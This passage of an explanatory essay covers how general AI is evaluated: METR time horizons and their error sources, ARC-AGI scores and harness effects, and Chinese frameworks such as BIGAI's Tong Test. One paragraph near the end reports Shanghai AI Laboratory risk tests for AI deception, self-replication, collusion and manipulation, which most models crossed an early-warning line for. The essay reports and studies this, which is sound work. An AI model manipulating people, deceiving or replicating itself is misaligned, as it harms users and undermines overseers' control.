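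In March 2026, METR believed that the choice of tasks caused more uncertainty than the choice of curve. Its published intervals include this uncertainty and often range from about half the estimate to about double it.

### Do errors in the human times matter?

METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated the rest. It later calculated that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for single human attempts. The tasks that seem longest are also more likely to have had their lengths overestimated, which may inflate the best models' horizons. Under one approach, those horizons would be about 30% lower, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

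ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis in November 2026 with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable:

- Their confidence intervals became 14% wider.
- They rose by 28–47% when the analysis took failed human attempts into account.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

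The trend is more stable than the horizon itself because an error that changes every task's length by the same factor doesn't change the number of doublings. Suppose the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year, which is four doublings. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thought, the horizon rises from 2 hours to 32, which is still four doublings. But if only the long tasks take twice as long, it rises from 1 hour to 32, which is five doublings.

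ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this second kind of error. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical professional, and the true doubling time would be different. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a related concern about the time estimates for long tasks. So the reanalysis is good evidence that random errors didn't create the trend, but it can't rule out errors that grow with the length of the task.

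METR left out failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Including those attempts would raise the horizons, while correcting for noise in the task lengths would probably lower the longest horizons. Making only one of these changes could give a worse estimate than making neither.

The 80% horizons are more disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't allow for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR's own alternative curves mostly raise the 80% horizons of recent models instead, by up to 100%. The post adds that its correction would push forecast dates back by no more than about a year, because it lowers the trend without changing its slope.

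### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also measure how often agents succeed at requests from their own staff. For *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at its researchers' requests, and grouped the requests by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention, while METR's agents work without such help.

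OpenAI also announced in September that it had built a "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement describes what the system can sometimes do with supervision. An 80% horizon is a much stricter standard because it requires the system to succeed four times out of five.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's measure with internal data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's November follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Naam estimated that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

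But Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so it isn't a METR measurement. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. METR's November results also suggest a smaller gap. The longest 50% horizon was 27 hours, and 80% horizons have been about a tenth to a quarter as long, so the longest 80% horizon would be about 3 to 7 hours. That is still 14 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

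Messy requests and missing context probably explain part of the gap. Naam's critics have also objected that some requests are impossible, which could explain another part. Suppose 15% of the requests given to the model with an 8-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 can't be completed, for example because a file is missing. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the model must complete 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon falls from 1.6 hours to about 20 minutes, although its ability hasn't changed. If 20% of requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. The companies could measure this effect by asking people to attempt a sample of the same requests.

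Naam's finding about growth challenges METR more seriously than the difference in level does, because METR's defence of its measure relies on the trend being similar elsewhere. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. But four months at one company is a short record, and the work was changing. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents more high-level work than before. If, as agents improve, researchers also give them harder requests of the same length, the internal horizon will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

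## Should intelligence be measured by how efficiently a system learns?

A time horizon describes what a system can do, regardless of how much training it needed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that tests of skill don't measure intelligence, because developers can give a system skill at a task with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC tests based on his paper have been good at exposing things AI could not yet learn. But they don't measure efficiency as he defined it, and a high score can come from either a general model or a system built for the test.

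### Skill and learning

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and can probably learn other difficult things. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its designers may have done most of the learning and the program may be unable to do anything else.

DeepMind treats learning as one of ten faculties, while Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. His definition takes into account the scope of tasks, the system's priors and experience, and how difficult it is to generalise.

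The scope is the set of tasks under consideration. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, for example, but bad at finding the longest one. Chollet concludes that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense, and that evaluators should compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people.

Priors are the knowledge about a task that a system has when it starts to learn. Experience is the new, relevant information it receives while learning. Knowledge of French hardly counts as a prior for chess, and repeating a lesson the system has already learned adds no experience.

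Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from the practice examples. Suppose a system has to label points on a line. During practice it learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The test point is −0.1, which should be labelled "true". The simple rule fails, but a program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. The second program is longer, and the extra length seemed unnecessary during practice.

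### The formula

Chollet measures information by the length of computer programs. $H(a)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $a$, and $H(a\mid b)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $a$ when it has $b$ to work from. For a given task, let $S$ be the shortest program that performs well enough on the test, $R$ the shortest program that does perfectly in practice, and $B$ the system before it starts learning. Then priors $P$ and generalisation difficulty $G$ are:

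$$P=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid B)}{H(S)},\qquad G=\frac{H(S\mid R,B)}{H(S)}$$

Experience $E$ adds up how much each step of practice reduces the information that the system still lacks, again as a fraction of $H(S)$. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is an average over the tasks $T$ in its scope:

$$I=\underset{T\,\in\,\text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\,\frac{G_T}{P_T+E_T}\right]$$

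Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill the system must reach, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. The full version also weights each possible course of training by its probability, which penalises a system that learns the task only some of the time.

Suppose two systems learn a task with $G=0.4$, both start with $P=0.2$, and $\theta_T$ and $\omega_T$ are both 1. The first system needs experience of 0.3, so it scores $0.4/(0.2+0.3)=0.8$. The second needs 0.6, so it scores $0.4/(0.2+0.6)=0.5$. A third system has the complete solution built in, so $P=1$ and $G=0$, and it scores 0 however well it performs.

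An employer has good reason to prefer a system that already knows the job, even if another system learns more efficiently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. His measure is most useful for predicting how a system will cope with a task that nobody prepared it for.

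### One puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published with the definition, has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three input grids with their correct outputs, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

In one task, a red shape moves toward a blue shape until they touch. Suppose the red shape in the first example starts three squares to the left of the blue one and moves right to meet it. The rule could be "move three squares to the right". In the second example, the red shape starts five squares above the blue one and moves down, which rules out that answer but not "move until the shapes touch". The new input may have a different gap and direction. The test taker must choose the size of the output grid and draw all of it, and gets no credit if any square is wrong.

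The format is meant to control for both priors and experience. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with or acquire very early: that objects hold together, that some things pursue goals, and how small numbers and basic geometry work. They contain no words or learned symbols such as arrows. Every test taker also gets the same few examples. IQ tests such as Raven's matrices look similar, but Chollet complains that the knowledge they require is never stated.

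### From grids to games

ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, now runs three versions of the test. ARC-AGI-1 is the original. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the grids but has harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with what ARC Prize describes as "novel, video-game-like environments". The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to try things, work out how the game behaves and decide what to aim for.

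ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from a hidden test set. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, because the foundation has to send the puzzles to the developers' computers, where those models run. Competition entries run offline on a fully private set.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists verified scores up to 20 November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) adds the scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every developer's model.

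| Version | Human testing | Highest score for a commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private set | 98.5%, shared by ten models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two members of the public solved each puzzle | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | People can solve every game | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, software that preserves the model's reasoning | As above | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

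Ten models share the top score on ARC-AGI-1, so it can no longer distinguish between the best systems. Its score on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index would be 1, the maximum.

The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is weak evidence of how well any one person would do. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved, which guaranteed the 100% figure. If each of ten people had a 40% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them would solve it about 95% of the time.

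*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes a similar criticism of ARC-AGI-1. It suggests that the foundation's two testers, who scored 97% and 98%, may not have been typical, and cites a separate study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. AI passed that average well before it matched the two testers.

### Cost and number of actions

ARC Prize also reports the cost of each run because, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". Chollet's formula measures a different kind of efficiency, which counts information but not money, time or computing. In 2019, he mentioned computing costs only as something other definitions might include.

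The *Results* table omits costs, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists them for September's record scores. Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 with the standard software and 99.9% for $18,817 with an adapter that preserved its reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2025, the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles at less than $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

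For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation also compares how many actions systems and people take. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The number of actions is closer than cost to what Chollet meant by experience, because each action gives the player new information about the game. However, this number doesn't include moves a model tries out in its reasoning before it acts.

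### Why do scores rise so quickly?

Scores have risen faster on each version of ARC-AGI than on the one before. ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for years, and ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose only from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning competition score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software.

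The gains could come from better general learning, training aimed at the tests, expensive searches through possible answers, or better software around the model. The last of these is the easiest to check.

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to software that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Sol completed all six levels of one game with OpenAI's software, although no leading model had got past the first level with the official software. ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Astra scored 96.7% with an adapter, even with its reasoning effort set to "none", which was 34 points above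 its best result with the standard software.

Constantin also objects to the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the adapter. With the standard software, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The best score under those conditions has since reached 81.2%, so better software can't explain all of the progress.

Search doesn't explain these results well either. With the standard software, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost less because more careful reasoning led to fewer actions. The winner of the ARC-AGI-2 competition passed 90% despite a limit on how much computing each entry could use. Cheap search can solve some of the puzzles, though. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program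 with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

Targeted training is harder to rule out. Hidden puzzles stop a system from memorising the answers, but not from practising on thousands of similar puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* discusses new forms of overfitting and contamination. Yi-Chia Chen's system, which scored the 91.25%, is a competition entry, a category the foundation describes as purpose-built. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch. Specialised systems can therefore score highly on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2's 95.8% is only a few points above Chen's result, and nobody could tell from the scores alone which system was general-purpose.

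How models play the games is better evidence of general learning. In July, Claude Opus 5 raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 30.2%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it completed five public games that no earlier model had completed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it translated tasks into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. Astra wrote down each game's rules in a shorthand it invented. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind, called the result impressive but said that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended work.

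A system's first score on a new version of the test may be the best guide, because developers have had no chance to train for it. The models of March 2026 had nearly mastered the grids but scored almost nothing on the games. This suggests their skill with grids was narrower than it looked, although the software that discarded their reasoning must account for part of the drop.

### What does a high score prove?

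Chollet expected some of these difficulties. In 2019 he warned that ARC might have shortcuts, proposed public competitions to find them, and planned to keep adding puzzles. His foundation still works this way. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says its tests measure the "residual gap" between that and current AI. A low score points to a gap, and a high score shows that this gap has closed but not that others have. Constantin notes that the benchmark's creators did not claim Astra was AGI. They plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

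This is a sensible reply, since no finite test could prove that a system can learn *any* human skill. It is also more modest than Chollet's suggestion in 2019 that a system with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called the idea highly speculative and compared it to Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities. Nobody appears to have shown that Chen's system can learn such a range of tasks from a few demonstrations.

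The tests also measure only part of the formal definition. No general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program, so evaluators would have to estimate every term in the formula. Chollet acknowledged that ARC gave no figure for generalisation difficulty, and he hoped to estimate it from how well people did on each puzzle. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 provide a fixed number of examples instead of measuring how many a system needs. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring how efficiently a system learns, because it counts the system's actions.

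Priors are the largest omission. Chollet wrote that evaluators should not use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. By that rule, they should not use it on today's leading models, which have learned from huge amounts of text and code, and possibly from many ARC-like puzzles. These models' scores show what they can do with a few examples after all that training, and developers don't publish enough about the training for anyone to subtract its effect.

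Chollet also proposed a test that would measure experience more directly. A developer would train a system on one video game, such as Dota 2. An independent evaluator would then measure how much practice the system needed to reach a set standard in variants of the game that the developer had never seen. The test still wouldn't account for the head start of a language model that had read about similar games.

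## How do Chinese institutions evaluate general AI?

Chinese institutions use different methods to evaluate general AI, based on different theories. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) studies how an AI agent behaves in a simulated home. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence run platforms that test models on many existing benchmarks. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, helps write test standards for companies. BIGAI's Tong Test comes closest to a full theory of AGI. Its results show that leading models of 2025 performed poorly in a simulated home, but not how far those models were from a child's level. The results also leave out the values that are essential in the theory.

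### Why BIGAI puts the test in a home

BIGAI's *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AGI must cope with whatever happens where people live, so evaluators should test it through "dynamic embodied physical and social interactions". ARC takes the opposite approach, using puzzles that contain as little of everyday life as possible so that nobody benefits from knowing about it. "Tong" comes from the Chinese character for "general".

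Peng and colleagues think evaluators can properly assess a system's everyday common sense only by putting the system in situations that require it. For example, a household robot might come across a crying baby, or a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside a spilled cup of coffee. Without being told what to do, it has to work out that the baby needs attention and that the bill isn't rubbish. If a small child asks it for sharp scissors, it shouldn't simply obey.

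They list five features of an AGI. It can do an unlimited range of tasks, sets tasks for itself, shares human values, understands cause and effect, and has a body, which may be virtual. In their account, values give the agent a goal, and it uses causal knowledge to work out how to reach that goal. For example, a hungry monkey wants bananas but can't jump two metres, so it climbs the tree.

Peng and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were not AGI, partly because they worked only with language and didn't set their own tasks. Models now interpret images and operate computers, so the first reason is out of date, but it is still worth testing whether they set their own tasks.

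### Generating tasks without limit

Peng and colleagues argue that if 100 tasks are too few to make a system general, then so are 101, and so on for any number. The same reasoning would prove that no number of grains makes a heap. A better argument for generating new tasks is that developers can't train a system on a test that doesn't exist yet.

The Tong Test defines a task as a pair of states:

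$$T=(\phi_{\text{initial}},\phi_{\text{target}})$$

Here $\phi_{\text{initial}}$ is the set of states that count as the start, and $\phi_{\text{target}}$ is the set that count as success. In one task, a cup is empty at the start and full at the end. Each is a set because many details, such as the colour of the tablecloth, don't matter. The software represents a room as a graph of objects, their relationships and their changing properties. It creates tasks by choosing a start and an end from the possible states. Replacing the cup with a vase, or adding a thirsty grandfather, gives a new task.

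Because no evaluator can run unlimited tasks, Peng and colleagues accept that a finite set must represent the rest. A random sample can do this quite well. With 400 tasks, a success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But the result applies only to the mix of tasks that the software tends to produce. If all 400 tasks involved moving a cup, they would still test a narrow skill.

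Researchers at BIGAI and Peking University have built a working task generator, which He, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents*. An agent explores an unfamiliar simulated room while the software records what the agent sees and the names and positions of objects. Simple rules turn these records into questions with known answers, such as how many chairs there are. AI models write the instructions for other tasks, such as finding an object. The agent then attempts some of the tasks, which produces more records and more tasks. The software also recombines old tasks, so that "find the object with this name" becomes "find the object in this picture".

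The generator can produce large tests with little effort, and it made 87,876 tasks in two rounds across ten scenes. Many of the tasks resembled one another, however, so the total overstates their variety. Among the first-round tasks for which GPT-4o wrote the instructions, about 54% were distinct by the researchers' measure, compared with 31% without their method.

### Ability, values and the five levels

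The Tong Test has two parts. The ability system, U, covers vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. The value system, V, covers what the agent cares about.

Each of the five abilities has five levels of increasing task complexity. Peng and colleagues based these levels on milestones in infant development, expert judgement and the way AI has developed. Values also have five levels, from survival and physical needs, through emotional and social values, to the values of a group. Cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision, level 3 in motor skills, level 3 in reasoning and level 2 in values. A system receives six scores, one for each ability and one for values, based on the highest level of task it can complete in each.

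To test values, the evaluator gives the agent no instructions and watches whether it moves a cup that stands dangerously close to the edge of a table. Peng and colleagues would treat moving the cup as a sign that the agent values safety.

An agent that leaves the cup alone is harder to interpret. It may not have noticed the cup, may be unable to pick it up, or may have learned not to touch people's belongings without asking. The evaluator could check by telling the agent to move the cup. If it succeeds, it already had the ability, and the first result reflects its propensity.

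*A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third part to the theory, the cognitive architecture (C), which selects values to pursue and skills to use, and turns them into tasks. The paper calls an agent that reaches human level in all three parts a "Tong Agent". Unlike DeepMind's framework, this theory makes claims about how an agent works inside, which behavioural tests can support only indirectly.

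### Can a score be converted into a child's age?

BIGAI wants to express an AI system's general ability as a human age. *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into three stages. The general stage corresponds roughly to a child's first six years, the specialised stage to expertise in one field, and the applicable stage to reliable work in the real world. The researchers ran tests only for the general stage.

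To build the age scale, the researchers collected 333 valid questionnaires from parents of children aged three to six. The parents rated 124 behaviours from −2 (the child can't do it at all) to 2 (the child can do it fully). One behaviour was warning a parent who was carrying a pile of books toward a puddle. The researchers then looked for the behaviours that improved most at each age. Finding patterns improved most between four and five, while guessing numbers and understanding intentions improved most between five and six.

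Peng and colleagues then removed tasks they considered unsuitable for machines, including counting to ten and direct tests of memory and calculation, because these are easy for machines. Removing easy tasks helps evaluators find weaknesses, but it distorts the age scale. Suppose a system matches six-year-olds on 60 of 100 tasks, and the evaluators remove 50 of those 60. The system now matches six-year-olds on 10 of the remaining 50 tasks, so its score falls from 60% to 20% even though its ability hasn't changed.

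The 2026 article also compares six-year-olds with four older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models from Alibaba and ByteDance. Each model attempted eight household tasks ten times, and the researchers marked the attempts by hand. Some models came close to the children's level at packing a suitcase, but all did much worse at building blocks, jigsaw puzzles and tidying rooms.

However, the children's scores came from their parents' ratings. A parent's opinion that a child can do a jigsaw isn't the same as a model's success at moving pieces with a virtual body, so the gap between the children's and models' scores can't be converted into years. Peng and colleagues acknowledge their reliance on parents' judgement and propose observing children directly.

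BIGAI also develops its own agent, TongTong, and presented version 3.0 in March 2026. A newspaper report by Liang He (2026), *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相*, describes this version as having the mind of a child of five or six. BIGAI built both the agent and the scale, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### Eight household tasks

The score of 24.53 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from a larger experiment. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on similar tasks, each marked out of 100.

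| Task | What earns marks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best of 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | Correct answers | 48.0 | 54.0 (o3) |
| Choosing a gift | Correct answers | 68.1 | 69.1 (GPT-5) |
| Building blocks | Similarity to the target shape | 10.0 | 12.5 (Doubao-1.5-vision-pro) |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Pieces in the right place | 5.1 | 8.0 (Grok 3) |
| Working out what buttons do | Correct answers | 3.3 | 5.0 (Doubao-1.5-vision-pro) |
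| Setting a table | Neat and sensible arrangement | 26.7 | 28.7 (GPT-5) |
| Tidying a room | Share of items put away correctly | 22.8 | 23.2 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Packing a bag | Points for suitable items | 12.4 | 12.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| **Average** | | **24.5** | |

The leaderboard on BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first, with 24.53, and GPT-5 fourth, with 21.54. Several tasks give partial credit, so the site is misleading when it says the scores measure how often each model completes the tasks.

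The average also combines very different scores on different kinds of task. Gemini averaged 58 on tasks that end in a written answer, counting objects and choosing gifts, but only 15 on the five tasks where it had to arrange or move things. Its main difficulty was turning what it saw into a useful series of actions.

The simulator's interface could have raised or lowered these scores. At each step, the model receives three camera views and a written list of objects with their names, colours and positions. It replies with a command, such as to walk to a cup and pick it up, and the software moves the virtual body. This removes much of the work of recognising objects and controlling the hands. But Zhang and colleagues gave the models no separate memory system or other agent software, which they accept may have limited performance. Such software made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score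 on ARC-AGI-3.

Zhang and colleagues included no human baseline because they assumed that people could reliably do these everyday activities. But people who can set a table might still struggle to do it by choosing commands from a list. Until a group of people uses the same controls, nobody can tell how much of the models' difficulty comes from the controls.

In August 2026, Fu, Wang and colleagues at BIGAI acknowledged several of these problems in *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence*. They describe the interface as constrained, call for a human baseline, and warn that many scores are bunched near zero. The jigsaw task, for example, reveals little about which model is better. Qwen-VL-plus scored 7.7 on it and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.1, even though Qwen-VL-plus had the second-lowest average of all 17 models.

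Fu and colleagues also say that the experiment didn't separately score a model's values or its ability to set its own tasks. By their rules, a strong result in one required area can't make up for missing evidence in another, so even a perfect score on the eight tasks would be only partial evidence of general ability. The models on the leaderboard date from 2025, so the results can't show how well the systems of late 2026 would do.

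### Questions about an unfamiliar room

BIGAI's other leaderboard, on its *General Testing* page, lists a human baseline of 74.74 and a score of 67.70 for OpenAI's o3. The results come from 848 of the automatically generated tasks, which He and colleagues gave to eight models and seven people.

| Type of question | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 81.0 | 84.8 |
| Counting reflections in mirrors | 98.0 | 83.0 |
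| Saying whether an object is in view | 43.6 | 62.4 |
| Naming an object | 42.0 | 74.5 |
| Marking an object's position | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| Counting patterns | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| Describing how objects relate | 94.0 | 89.0 |
| **Average** | **67.7** | **74.7** |

People scored lower than every model on the mirror questions. Many ignored the instruction to count only reflections and counted the real objects instead. Most scenes had no mirror, so the right answer was often zero. Without this category, o3's average falls to 62.6 and the human average to 73.4, which widens the gap from 7 points to nearly 11.

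The baseline of only seven people is weak, but at least they answered the same questions as the models. The experiment's most useful finding is how uneven the models were, with o3 better than people at describing how objects relate but far worse at naming them.

The same model scored 22.88 on the household tasks. It didn't need to move anything to answer the questions in the table, so 67.70 isn't evidence that o3 was close to human level at acting in a home. He and colleagues tested movement separately by giving two older models 100 navigation tasks. GPT-4o found its target within ten steps 62% of the time, compared with 38% for o1. o1 often walked away from a target it had already spotted.

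### A Beijing standard for AGI at home

In May 2026 these ideas became part of an official standard, the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *家庭环境通用人工智能视觉心智能力测试规范* (2026). BIGAI drafted it with Peking University, Alibaba, iFlytek and others, and it took effect on 1 September. It defines AGI as AI that learns and generalises efficiently and can set and complete tasks nobody defined in advance. The standard describes how developers, users and outside testers can measure a system's visual understanding of a home, but it sets no score at which a system counts as AGI.

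The first measure is task generalisation:

$$T=\mu-\gamma\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the system's average accuracy across task categories, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those accuracies, and $\gamma$, usually between 0.5 and 2, sets the penalty for uneven performance. In the standard's example, one unnamed model averages 29.9% on eight household tasks with a standard deviation of 12.7, so with $\gamma=1$ it scores 17.2%. A second model scores 10.8%. The children in the example average 66.8%, which would give them a score of 54.7%. The standard gives no source for the children's figures, but Peng and Zhang helped to draft it, so the figures may again be parents' ratings.

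Consistency is valuable in a household robot, but the penalty can produce odd rankings. A system that scored 20% in every category would score 20% overall and beat the first model despite having a lower average.

Accuracy in each category also includes irrelevant tasks that the system correctly ignores. If half of the tasks are irrelevant, a system that never moves gets 50%. A tester should therefore report separately how many useful tasks the system completed.

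The second measure is for tasks that the system sets itself:

$$A=\alpha R+(1-\alpha)C$$

$C$ is the share of task types that the system completes. $R$ is the relevance of its tasks, which software calculates by comparing their wording with a list of real household needs. The suggested value of $\alpha$ is 0.5. A system that completes three of eight task types, with a relevance of 0.6, would score about 0.49.

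$R$ averages a task's similarity to every need on the list, so a vague task such as "do some housework" could score higher than a specific and useful one such as "wipe up the spilled milk". Neither measure covers values, so the standard tests only part of the Tong Test's theory.

### Benchmark platforms, industry standards and risk tests

OpenCompass, an open-source platform from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lets researchers and companies run many tests on a model under one system, but it has no comparable theory of how intelligence develops. It supports more than 100 sets of test questions in areas including knowledge, reasoning, science, language and programming (OpenCompass Team, *OpenCompass*, 2026). Users can find a model's weaknesses and improve it. The results give a broad picture of what a model can do, but they are subject to the faults of the underlying benchmarks, including contamination.

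Its most distinctive feature is its two-step marking. Fixed rules check each answer first, and another AI model can then review any answer they reject. In the train test, for example, the AI judge could accept "9.15 am" after a rule had rejected it. But when an answer has to pass only one of the two checks, a lenient judge can inflate the score. Suppose the rules correctly accept 700 of 1,000 answers, and another 40 are right but oddly worded. If the judge accepts all 40, along with 5% of the 260 wrong answers, the tested model scores 75.3% instead of 74%.

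FlagEval, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also hosts many kinds of test, including some with images. Zhang and colleagues praise its breadth and ease of use, but object that it has no virtual environment for a model to act in or robot for it to control. This limits its use for choosing a household robot, but not for choosing a model to summarise documents.

CAICT tests AI that acts in the physical world. It worked with more than 40 other organisations to draft China's first industry standard for embodied AI, which took effect on 1 June 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026). The standard covers basic abilities, reasoning and carrying out whole tasks. Testers can use fixed or changing simulations, real environments or a combination. *具身智能领域首个行业标准正式发布* (Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that the accompanying library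 has more than 10,000 tasks of 300 types, from factories, homes, shops and logistics. Unlike BIGAI, CAICT aims to give a growing industry a common way to compare products, and companies can use the standard without accepting any theory of AGI.

Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests for hazards, as do government bodies in Britain and the United States. The American tests have included Chinese models. The laboratory's July 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covered seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. For each risk, it used a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for an intolerable level. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had also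 crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but that result is more than a year old and is weak evidence about current systems.

These tests don't require a system to be general, because a model could be dangerous in chemistry but bad at everyday tasks such as packing a suitcase. China is not a member of the International Network, so it doesn't take part in that group's work on shared methods.

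### Does general intelligence need a body and values?

BIGAI argues for giving AI a body partly because children learn how objects behave by pushing, dropping and stacking them, and learn about other people by interacting with them. Peng and colleagues cite research in which language models did worse than children on causal problems, which may require exploration that text can't replace. The household results also support testing AI in action, since o3 could describe how objects relate but scored only 10 out of 100 at building with blocks.

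Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023) reports that Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, called the Tong Test "fairly reasonable" but said it measured "human-capable AGI", not AGI in general. On this view, a system could be highly general without living as people do. It might learn by running programs and seeing the results, or by controlling scientific instruments. People who can't move their limbs can still reason, learn and plan, so having general intelligence can't require control of a body, even if most people use their bodies while acquiring it.

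BIGAI's household tests show whether a system can act sensibly in a home. That ability matters if AGI is defined by the full range of human work, which includes caring for children and cleaning houses. The results can't show whether AI needs a body to become generally intelligent. To find out, researchers would have to train similar systems with and without experience of acting in an environment, then compare them on unfamiliar problems that require no body.

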